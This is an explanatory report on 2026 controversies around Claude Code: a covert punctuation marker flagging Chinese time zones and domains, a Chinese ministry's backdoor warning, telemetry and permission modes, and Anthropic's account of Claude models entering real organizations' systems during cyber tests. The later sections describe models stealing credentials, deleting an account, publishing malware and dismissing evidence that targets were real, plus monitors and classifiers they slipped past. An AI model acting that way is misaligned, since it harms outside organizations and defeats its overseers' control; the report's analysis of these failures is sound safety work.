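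The end date is less certain. An Anthropic engineer promised to remove the marker in "tomorrow's release", which the press took to mean 1 July, but he did not give a version number, and accounts differ on whether 2.1.197 or 2.1.198 removed it. Agentpedia names 2.1.197 and says it came out in the early hours of 1 July. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) puts the release of 2.1.198 at 06:17 UTC the same day, so both versions fit the promised date. None of the more than thirty entries in Anthropic's release notes, *v2.1.198*, mentions the marker, though they cover changes as small as table borders. According to Agentpedia, the public notes for 2.1.197 do not mention it either.

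Thereallo, Schmalbach and Khan all found the code in 2.1.196, but none of them reported on a later version, so the primary analyses don't show which version removed it. NVDB's list of affected versions also ends at 2.1.196, which makes 2.1.197 the more likely answer, but NVDB did not publish a test.

### Anthropic's explanation

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer who works on Claude Code, wrote on X that the marker was "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent account abuse by unauthorized resellers and to protect against distillation. He said the team had since built stronger defences and had "been meaning to take this down for a while". Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the team had already meant to remove it. The code was still in the newest version on 30 June, and Anthropic promised to remove it almost as soon as people noticed it.

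Tu (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, observed that Anthropic did not dispute the developers' technical findings and did not explain why it had not disclosed the mechanism. The March date does not quite fit, because the code was not yet in version 2.1.90. Perhaps the team began work in March and released the result in early April. The marker was more than two months old by 12 June, so the American government's order of that date suspending foreign access to some models cannot have prompted the experiment, although Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggested that it may have.

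The lists are good evidence for the stated purpose. Some of the domains plainly belong to services that sell or reroute access to Claude, and the keywords include the names of all three companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation in February, with MiniMax spelled both forwards and backwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* had already described how Chinese labs got around the company's ban by buying access from commercial proxy services.

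The list also includes the shopping company JD.com and the video site Bilibili, which resale and distillation do not fully explain. A commenter on Hacker News suggested a simpler reason: many Chinese companies wanted their programmers to have Claude despite Anthropic's ban, and might have connected them through a proxy on the company network. A list of corporate domains would catch such traffic even if nobody was reselling Claude or training a model on its answers, and the time-zone check could help do the same. The marker was therefore probably also useful for enforcing the ban on Chinese users, a use Shihipar did not mention.

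Anthropic repeated this explanation after the ministry's warning and added that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). That restriction is in Anthropic's terms, but it is a weak answer to a complaint about secrecy. The marker also applied outside China, so a developer in Berlin who used a gateway on the domain list would have sent a marked line too.

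Malwarebytes noted on 7 July that Anthropic had not published a detailed technical account of the episode. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* lists open questions, including whether Anthropic's servers stored the markers and what, if anything, happened to an account that sent one. Neither can be determined from the code on a user's computer, which can show only what Claude Code wrote.

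### The ministry's notice compared with the code

The financial news site 华尔街见闻 reprinted the full Chinese text of the three-paragraph NVDB notice in *工信部：Claude Code存在安全后门隐患，危害严重*. NVDB wrote that it had found a "security backdoor risk" (安全后门隐患) in Claude Code and called the harm serious. It said a built-in monitoring mechanism could send sensitive information, such as the user's region and identity identifiers (身份标识), to remote servers without the user's consent. It told users of versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 to uninstall the program or upgrade to a version without the mechanism, and advised organisations to monitor what their programming tools sent out of their networks.

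The developers' findings support the version numbers. The first matches Schmalbach's comparison exactly, and the last is the version in which Thereallo, Schmalbach and Khan all found the marker. Together they reported on only five versions in that range, so the claim that every release in between contained the code is an inference, though a safe one. NVDB published no code and named no outside source. Its notice came more than a week after the developers' posts, and a reader of those posts could have written everything in it.

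The notice does not mention that Claude Code sent an ordinary date line, without the marker, whenever it connected directly to Anthropic. This would be a serious omission for a worldwide audience, since Thereallo thought the code stayed inactive for most users. It matters less in China, where many engineers reached Claude Code through foreign proxy services, often at their employers' expense, according to Quartz, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Of these engineers, the marker could affect those who connected by changing the address setting.

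The code supports the claim about location in a limited sense. The marker recorded whether the computer's clock was set to one of two Chinese time zones. It did not distinguish Beijing from Guangzhou, and it would have been wrong about a traveller who had not changed the clock. English-language reports, including the one by Reuters, wrote "geographic location", which could suggest an address or a point on a map. The Chinese word 地域 means a region, which is closer to what the marker recorded. But a reseller's server normally hides where its customers are, so even knowing whether a clock was set to a Chinese time zone could have told Anthropic something new.

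The claim about identity identifiers is harder to support. The marker contained no name, account number or device number, and thousands of people could have sent an identical one. At most, it revealed a kind of affiliation by showing that the user's gateway had an address on a list of mostly Chinese companies and resellers.

One detail in Thereallo's excerpt might explain the ministry's wording. The part of the program that added the date line to the system prompt also added the user's email address, if Claude Code had one. A request containing both would have linked the marker to an identifiable person. But the address was in plain text, labeled as the user's email address, and was not part of the hidden code. NVDB did not say what it meant by identity identifiers. The code does not support the claim if NVDB meant the marker, and if it meant the whole request, the claim is partly right but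 does not describe a secret mechanism.

"Without consent" is the ministry's strongest point. Claude Code showed users no message about the check and offered no setting for it, and the release notes didn't mention it. Anthropic documents a way to turn off its ordinary collection of usage data, and Penligent asked whether this would also have turned off the marker. It probably would not have, since the functions that Thereallo printed never check that setting. One defender on Hacker News argued that users had already agreed, because Anthropic's privacy policy covers the collection of information about how they use its services and about "technology on the devices you use to access the Services". A lawyer might accept that this wording includes a time zone, but it is much harder to believe that anyone who read it would have expected Claude Code to encode the time zone in the shape of an apostrophe.

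The marker was not a backdoor in the usual technical sense, which is a hidden way around a system's access controls, such as a secret password or a channel through which an outsider can run commands. Penligent checked for the typical features of a backdoor and found no evidence that the marker let anyone into a computer, ran commands, stole passwords or collected files. The marker sent out very small amounts of information and brought nothing in. The Chinese phrase is a little softer than the English headlines, because 隐患 means a hidden danger that may cause harm later. LegitMichel777 had made a similar argument, that a tool with full access to a user's files and command line could be open to far worse abuse if its maker was willing to hide things in it. That is a reason to distrust the maker, but it does not make the marker in the date line a backdoor.

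The ministry's advice was milder than its language. It recommended upgrading Claude Code, which accepted that newer versions no longer had the problem, and did not tell anyone to stop using it for good. Yuyuan Tantian left out the upgrade advice and the version numbers when it repeated the warning on 30 August, so its readers could not tell that the warning covered only releases from before July.

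### Surveillance or abuse prevention

Anthropic's defenders point out that the abuse was real. Belanger cites a *Washington Post* report that unauthorized sellers were offering Claude subscriptions worth $100 a month for as little as $12. Anthropic had good reason to find out which requests came through such sellers, and the marker was a limited way to do so, since it did nothing on a direct connection and reduced everything it examined to three bits. One Hacker News commenter called the result "functionally anonymous".

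They also defend the secrecy. Thereallo thought Anthropic could have sent the same information in a labelled, documented field, but the request passes through the gateway before it reaches Anthropic, and a dishonest operator could delete that field or fill in a harmless value. A signal hidden in punctuation works until the operator finds it. The operator then has to search each new version of Claude Code for another one, and a small reseller may not keep up.

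This argument justifies some secrecy, but not as much as Anthropic chose. Banks do not publish their fraud detection rules, but their customers know that the checks exist. Schmalbach similarly suggested that Anthropic could have disclosed that prompts may include routing information, without revealing where or how. This disclosure would have made some resellers look harder for the marker, but they already had reason to look, and anyone could decode the lists by reversing two simple steps.

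Those who call the marker surveillance give more weight to the kind of program it was in. The more access a tool has to a computer, the more its users rely on its maker to be open about what it does. Thereallo did not consider the feature malicious but wrote that hiding the signal "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Penligent noted that Anthropic recommends the address setting to companies that want a gateway for security and oversight. A company that followed this advice switched on a check that its security staff did not know about. They would probably have seen nothing odd if they had looked at the prompt on a screen.

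The marker's check looked for Chinese time zones, Chinese domains and Chinese AI companies, and a user could match the first two just by living in China or working for a company there. One Hacker News commenter wrote that if a Chinese program had tracked American users like this, the news would have been full of stories about Chinese espionage. The comparison is fair, although it leaves out that Anthropic had openly barred the users it was looking for. Belanger noted that the marker was also awkward for Anthropic because it had quarrelled with the Trump administration over refusing to let the government use Claude to surveil Americans.

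The marker was also easy for its targets to evade. A reseller could register a new domain, and a lab could change its computers' time zone. Thereallo concluded that it mostly punished "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things", because they had no reason to hide. "Punished" is too strong, since nobody has shown that a marked request led to a ban or a worse answer, but the marker did work best on people who were not trying to evade it. A few commenters thought Anthropic may have wanted only a temporary picture of where resale was happening, before anyone noticed the marker. If so, the weakness mattered less, and "experiment" is a fair description.

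The evidence establishes that the marker was covert, and the contents of the lists make an anti-abuse purpose very likely. Both can be true, since a company can secretly watch for people who break its terms. Calling the marker "surveillance" is reasonable if the word means checking users without telling them, but misleading if it suggests that Anthropic used the marker to read Chinese developers' code or follow individuals, which three bits could not do. Schmalbach declined to call it proven spyware and settled on "covert route fingerprinting", which is accurate.

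### Alibaba's ban

Alibaba acted before the ministry did. According to the Chinese technology site CNMO, it told employees in an internal notice on 3 July that they could not use Claude Code at work from 10 July, and recommended its own programming tool, Qoder, instead. The notice said that Claude Code had recently turned out to carry "back-door risks" and that Alibaba had put it on a list of high-risk software, according to the *South China Morning Post*, as quoted by Belanger.

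Alibaba had more reason for concern than most companies. The domain list included alibaba-inc.com and the domains of Alipay and Ant Group, its financial affiliate. An employee who used Claude Code through a gateway on one of those domains would have sent a marked line. CNMO also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Ant Group had given its staff corporate Claude accounts through a company in Singapore. Anthropic's terms exclude the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so Anthropic would have wanted to detect such an arrangement.

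Security alone does not explain the ban well. Anthropic had already promised to remove the code when Alibaba sent its notice, and five days later the ministry treated an upgrade as a sufficient fix. An anonymous source gave Reuters another reason, which Belanger repeats: Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of use. That risk had grown in June, when Anthropic accused the company of distillation. The ban also moved many programmers onto a product that Alibaba sells.

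## Developers' reports and Claude Code's permission settings

Yuyuan Tantian took its other charges against Claude Code from complaints on GitHub and from settings that Anthropic documents. It gave no issue numbers, so readers have to match each complaint to a GitHub report by date and details. The January complaint very likely matches a report, and the complaint about website domains probably does, but the claim about blocking is too vague to trace.

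### Requests every few seconds

Yuyuan Tantian wrote that Claude Code contacted an unnamed website so often that it resembled real-time monitoring. The site was almost certainly datadoghq.com, which belongs to Datadog, an American company whose software helps other companies find faults in their programs. In *Datadog's Big New Customer*, Jean Wang describes a GitHub report of 6 January from a user who saw Claude Code calling that address every few seconds throughout each session. The user complained that Anthropic had not disclosed the calls, and the issue was closed as "not planned".

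Wang writes for Hunterbrook Media, whose affiliated investment fund had bet on Datadog's shares and stood to gain if readers believed Anthropic was a large Datadog customer. The article's guesses about the size of the contract therefore call for more caution than its account of a public bug report.

The ordinary explanation is telemetry, the reports that many programs automatically send their makers about crashes, speed and which features people use. McCanna, in *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, independently recorded Claude Code's connections and classed the Datadog requests as usage logs and metrics. An analysis of the source code, openedclaude's *17 telemetry privacy operations*, found that Claude Code collected events for Datadog and sent them in batches every 15 seconds. That is less often than the January user reported, though the interval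 may have been shorter then. According to Wang, Anthropic could switch the Datadog reports on for some users and off for others, so many people may never have seen them.

Telemetry can look alarming when it goes wrong. In March, another user reported that Claude Code had repeatedly tried and failed to send its reports to Datadog, writing 1.2 million error lines in about 80 minutes.

The evidence about what the messages contained is indirect. Wang's summary of the January report gives their destination and frequency, but not their contents. zhanghandong found that the source code requires programmers to mark any text they log with a label whose name declares that the text is not code or a file path. This makes accidents less likely, but it relies on programmers to apply the label correctly. Anthropic states that Claude Code's usage telemetry contains "no prompt or response content", but this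 statement comes from instructions for its desktop app and describes data sent to Anthropic's own server, not to Datadog.

The complaint about disclosure was fair. The post leaves out that Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* tells companies that Claude Code sends "optional operational telemetry by default" and that they can turn it off, but the page doesn't mention Datadog. It also refers to version 2.1.116, so it is too recent to show what users could read in January. GitHub also collects usage data from its command-line tool unless the user opts out, so the practice is normal (GitHub, 2026). But GitHub's tool is open source and has a setting that prints each report on the user's screen instead of sending it, whereas the January user had to work from a proxy log.

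Yuyuan Tantian also criticised Anthropic for not giving the user a substantive reply. AI Productivity counted about 6,400 open issues for Claude Code and found that bots had closed nearly half of the closed ones. Nobody has shown whether a person or a bot closed this issue. Closing an issue as "not planned" without explanation is poor customer service, but with so many issues to handle, it is weak evidence that Anthropic had something to hide.

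### Domains sent to Anthropic

Claude Code has a tool called WebFetch for reading web pages. Before each fetch, it sends the site's domain to api.anthropic.com to check whether Claude may visit. For the page example.com/patients/smith, it sends only "example.com". Claude Almanac's *Settings and Configuration*, an unofficial guide, links this check to GitHub issue 6166, a privacy complaint about domains going to Anthropic. This is probably the complaint the post refers to.

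Anthropic calls the feature a "domain safety check" in its documentation and provides a setting that turns it off. The check keeps Claude away from sites on a blocklist and gives some protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides text in a web page or file to make the model follow their instructions instead of the user's.

For most users, Anthropic learns nothing new from the check, because Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, which have already handled the full address of any page it requests. The check matters more to companies that run Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Their prompts go to the cloud provider rather than Anthropic, but WebFetch still sends Anthropic the domains unless the companies change the setting.

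Some developers in China are in the same position. cncsmonster's *claude code fix webfetch preflight* examined Claude Code for people who connect it to other companies' models, such as those of China's Zhipu. Before the tool visited a site, it sent a check directly to Anthropic, ignoring the address setting that redirects everything else. A programmer in Beijing who never used a Claude model could still be telling an American company which sites the tool was about to visit. Yuyuan Tantian could have made a much better case by citing these users than by making the general complaint.

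The post's claim about timing is harder to confirm. cncsmonster's trace shows that the check happens before the fetch, but not when Claude Code asks the user for permission. If the check comes before the permission request, it has already revealed the domain by the time a user refuses the visit. Claude Code could ask first and check afterwards without weakening the protection, though it would sometimes ask about a site it then refused to open.

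McCanna and cncsmonster both found that Claude Code downloads the page directly to the user's computer, not through Anthropic's servers. It then sends the text to a model for summarising, through whichever provider the user has chosen.

### The claim about blocking

One short sentence in the post claims that Claude Code sometimes gets around "some blocking mechanisms" (部分拦截机制), which could mean a company firewall or Claude Code's own rules. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) records that Claude Code did not always enforce rules that users had set to keep it out of particular files. Anthropic had fixed this fault by February and publicly thanked the outsider who reported it. Nothing connects the fault to the post, but if it is what the unnamed developers noticed, they had found a bug.

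### Permission prompts and the option to skip them

A Claude model cannot open a file or run a command by itself. It proposes an action, and Claude Code either carries it out or blocks it. The permission mode determines who must approve the action. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes six modes, three of which are relevant to the post's accusations.

| Mode | Who approves risky actions | How a session starts in it |
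|---|---|---|
| Manual | The user, through a prompt | The default for everyone until 14 August 2026 |
| Auto | A second AI model, called the classifier | By the user's choice from March; by default on some plans from 14 August |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody, with a few exceptions | The user starts Claude Code with "dangerously-skip-permissions" or an equivalent setting |

In Manual mode, Claude Code needs the user's approval for most actions that change files, run commands or use the network, but not for reading files in the project folder.

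The user has to choose the "dangerously" option when starting Claude Code and cannot switch to it during an ordinary session. The first time, the user must accept responsibility in a dialog for whatever Claude does without checks, or Claude Code closes. Anthropic advises using the option only in an isolated environment where Claude cannot damage the computer, and warns that it offers "no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions". Employers can disable the option.

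The post's closing complaint that American companies can "skip permission checks" therefore blames the wrong party, because users skip them. Anthropic makes this easy, and many people do it. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks skipped, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It is unlikely that all of those sessions ran in isolated environments.

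### Auto mode

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan, according to AI News Hub's *Claude Code Gets Auto Mode With AI-Based Permission Controls* (2026). At first it was off by default. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic told developers to start the program with a special command and then select the mode.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The post gives the right date but omits the exceptions. Organisations on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in, as did customers using Claude through Anthropic's API or another company's cloud. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. Everyone else saw a notice and could leave auto mode by pressing two keys. Anthropic later removed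 most of the exceptions, and auto mode became the default on every plan from version 2.1.283.

When Claude proposes an action in auto mode, Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. It applies any rules the user has set to allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It suspends rules so broad that they would let almost any command through.
2. It approves actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder.
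3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, which blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, could do serious damage or seem to come from hostile text.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude learns the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

For example, the classifier would normally let Claude install the software components that a project lists, but would stop it from deleting stored data in bulk. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not the contents of files and web pages, so that instructions hidden there cannot influence it directly.

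Prompts cannot change the rules in step 1, as the post noted, but they can affect the classifier's decisions. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code, and explicit approval can lift some blocks. Such an instruction can get lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

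Anthropic says it changed the default because people had stopped reading the prompts and were approving 97 percent of them. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty prompts.

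The gap is too large to dismiss, but the study probably overstates the classifier's advantage, because the testers were working in a practice environment and had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic's figures also imply that 110 of the dangerous commands, about one in ten, got past both the person and the classifier.

In another test, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier, which at first missed 12 percent of them and still missed 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

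Anthropic acknowledges these limits in its documentation, which warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace human review of sensitive operations. The August announcement gives similar advice about high-stakes changes to live systems.

These results don't address the post's complaint that the AI now decides for the user. Even if a classifier is a better safeguard than a tired programmer, Anthropic could have been wrong to make it the default. According to the documentation, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. Yuyuan Tantian was right that users have less say by default, although it did not mention that they can change the setting.

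### Whether Anthropic wants to "see everything"

Yuyuan Tantian relied only on the GitHub complaints to conclude that Anthropic wants to see everything, and they do not support that conclusion. A company with that aim would gain little from telemetry that users can turn off, or from a domain check that gives it no new information about most of them.

Anthropic's servers already receive whatever Claude reads for direct customers, because the model runs there. The company's safety system also flags some sessions for review. For its August study, Anthropic used an AI model to grade flagged sessions from May and June, drawn only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. These details come from Anthropic's own announcement and are better evidence of monitoring than a proxy log, but the post appears to have used the announcement only for the date.

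Auto mode also extends what Claude can read. According to the current documentation, Claude Code prompts the user the first time Claude tries to open a file outside the project folder. The user can permanently refuse such reads or allow them all, in which case Claude can read files elsewhere on the computer without another prompt. A programmer who approves this prompt as quickly as the others may expose private documents unrelated to the project.

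Convenience and profit are enough to explain why Anthropic made auto mode the default. The company had a commercial reason to reduce permission prompts, since it wants customers to leave Claude working for hours on large tasks. It reported that Team and Enterprise customers using auto mode submitted about 25 percent more code changes for review, though those who adopted the mode may have been the heavier users. Its staff apparently like the mode too. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, by the developer Simon Willison (2026), reports that two members of the Claude Code team told him "almost every single person" at the company uses it.

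## The three organizations that Claude accessed without permission

On 30 July, a month before Yuyuan Tantian's post appeared, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models under test had entered the real systems of three organizations. This was much more serious than a hidden marker or a changed default. The post does not cite the intrusions, but they bear on its demand for third-party audits because almost everything known about them comes from Anthropic's review of its own records. Within six weeks, the company had found a fourth intrusion and withdrawn its explanation of the other three.

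### The tests and the open connection

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can attack computer systems, so that it can decide what safeguards the model needs. One common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, which security specialists also use for training. The tester hides secret information, the "flag", on a target machine and tells the model to break in and find it. The target belongs to an invented company and is on what should be a sealed network, so that nothing the model does can hurt anyone. The model keeps its safety training but runs without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, because those filters would stop the test.

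Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, supplied the environments where the intrusions happened. Anthropic told each model in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environments could reach the internet. Anthropic blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and has not explained who misunderstood what. It says neither company noticed until late July.

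The prompts also did not tell the models which systems were off limits. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs that went wrong lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a person or program monitoring them would have had plenty of time to step in.

### From OpenAI's disclosure to Anthropic's

Anthropic looked for cases of unauthorized access by Claude because of an accident at its rival OpenAI. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

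Anthropic began its own review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding suspicious transcripts. It had identified three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the affected organizations. When it published its account on 30 July, it had still not reached one of the three. The two it did reach had not noticed the intrusions.

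The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found six that ended in an intrusion, four of them against the same organization. The earliest was in April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised its clients that two disclosures in nine days showed the risk was no longer hypothetical, though they did not prove an industry pattern.

In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that the earlier search, done by an AI agent, had missed. One contained an intrusion from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September, together with a much longer analysis of the first three incidents.

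By then the company had repeated the search on a far larger scale, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, including those from training exercises and tests unrelated to hacking. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The total is therefore seven runs in four incidents, and the earliest is from January, not April.

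### What the models did

| Model | Harm | Behaviour once signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and users' data from a company and deleted a user account | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Considered the possibility, dismissed it and continued |
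| Internal research model | Entered one outside system, downloaded files and left a remote-control program | Decided it was in a replica of the internet, but later recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early Opus 4.6 (disclosed in September) | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's private information | Treated the machine as part of the exercise, after trying to abandon the task |

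Opus 4.7's fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. When the model could not find the flag where it was supposed to look, it came across the real company's website and attacked it. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In July, Anthropic reported that the model had stolen credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to the September account, in the most aggressive run the model had also downloaded every user's email address, collected chat histories and deleted an account. The attack ended when the company's server stopped responding.

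Anthropic later replayed parts of this transcript and interrupted the model, Opus 4.7, with questions. The model said 89 percent of the time that the company was real and 75 percent of the time that the model itself had authorization. When asked who had given the authorization, it admitted every time that it had none. In other replays, Anthropic added a notice to the company's system saying that access was not permitted. The model then acted against the company about 23 percent of the time, down from 69 percent, and most of the remaining actions were reading. The model would usually respect a prohibition, but it did not check on its own whether it had permission.

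Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where most Python programmers get their software. It spent most of its session trying to open an account there. At one point it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

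Early on, the model came close to recognizing that it was on the real internet. It wrote that PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet" and, a step later, that publishing the package on the real site would be "NOT okay". But in the same passage it decided that the internet was probably simulated, and it never seriously reconsidered. One reason was that the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

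Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing it piece by piece to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion at only about 1 percent of its steps.

The internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model ran many checks on whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. It then tried to enter several neighbouring machines, assuming they were targets for other contestants, and got into one. Later it saw the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

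In July Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism", partly because the newest of the three models had behaved best. In replays starting when that model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts, which made the original result look more like luck. Anthropic does not know how often the model would have stopped later.

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task. A fault in Anthropic's test software kept the task running, and the model tried to quit seven more times. Between those attempts, it found an outside machine and took it over. Anthropic has studied this run less closely than the others. It is least worried about this run because the model repeatedly tried to quit, though the model never considered in its reasoning whether it had authorization.

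### Why 1 in 23,500 is not a risk rate

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. That rate comes from cybersecurity tests that the models took with their safeguards off. Hardly any customer uses Claude under those conditions, so the rate doesn't measure the chance that Claude will break into something when a customer uses it. The six runs also aren't independent events, because four of them repeated one test with the same badly chosen company name.

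The total is also hard to interpret because it counts runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic has not said how many of them had an open connection. The September figures would give a rate of seven runs in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million, but only because the larger search included so much material unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic built a simulation of the situation, with a realistic but fake internet and a task that the model could not complete within the rules. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These figures do not measure the risk in ordinary use, because another AI steered each run to draw out bad behaviour. Any model that concluded the situation was fake was also correct.

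Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack a computer, and that is plausible for the most extreme acts. But Mythos 5 also tried to get past limits in simulations of ordinary programming work. When the company gave models jobs they could not finish without crossing the boundary of their test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

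### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This means Anthropic attributed them more to faults in the software that runs the test (the harness) and mistakes in setting the test up than to the model acting against its developers' intentions.

The July view has a lot in its favor. Anthropic had given the models false information and told them to attack. They used a connection that someone had left open, while OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier. None of them pursued any goal except the flag, and none tried to hide what it had done. If the network had been sealed, nobody outside would have been harmed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also attributed the cause to the "evaluation supply chain", meaning the outside companies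 that build and run such tests. But the article was more critical of the models, and described Mythos 5 as acting "on a false premise it defended against contrary evidence".

A British case is harder to reconcile with the July view. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake cannot explain the actions.

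Anthropic gave up its July position in two steps. On 31 August it described the incidents as both a security failure and two alignment problems. On 9 September it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now calls the two problems biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which a model keeps working on a task even when that could cause harm.

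The best evidence for the change comes from replays of the Mythos 5 run. When Anthropic altered the transcript to make the internet look more real, the model more often acknowledged that it might be, but it took the same actions about as often. The model abandoned its original plan only when told unambiguously that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload its package in 22 percent of attempts. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time three steps later.

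Anthropic also looked for signs of unspoken doubt in the models' internal activity. It found some, but considers them weak evidence.

Comparing different models in the same position tests the July view more directly. Anthropic took the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and had nine models choose the next step. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to go ahead every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23 percent of the time. All nine had the same misleading prompt and open connection, so the setup cannot explain the difference. Newer models did not always do better, though. When given the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined.

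Anthropic says that leaving certain exercises out of Mythos 5's training probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The exercises were designed to teach a model to respect limits, and included an impossible task that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on Anthropic's safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls this decision "a mistake stemming from imperfect information".

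No single label fits all four incidents. The early Opus 4.6 run is the closest to an operational failure, since the model tried to quit and the software prevented it. Opus 4.7 ignored the obvious question of whether it had permission, but a clear notice would probably have stopped it. The July description of the Mythos 5 incident no longer holds. The open connection made the harm possible, but the model kept going for hours despite having enough evidence to stop.

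### What Anthropic changed

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It also paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. It built a monitor that checks each action before it happens, blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Testing has since resumed. Anthropic asked every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to new rules, most of which answer something that had gone wrong:

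- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every test.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task is solvable, because a model whose target is missing tends to look for another one.
- Write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor the run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

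ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* listed the transfer of 150 product engineers to security work among the new measures. But Anthropic says the transfer was part of a campaign that began in April, and that most of the teams had met their targets by early summer, before anyone knew of the intrusions. The company admits that it overlooked tests run by outside partners during the campaign.

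Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. It reports that its new blocking monitor reliably catches such behaviour, and that the filters on its public models would have stopped all three incidents. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode was less effective. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's, possibly because that run so closely resembled an ordinary exercise.

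The most worrying result was that a monitor that reads transcripts after the event flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50 percent. Anthropic is working on a fix, but until it is in place, a model's mistaken reasoning may also mislead the monitor.

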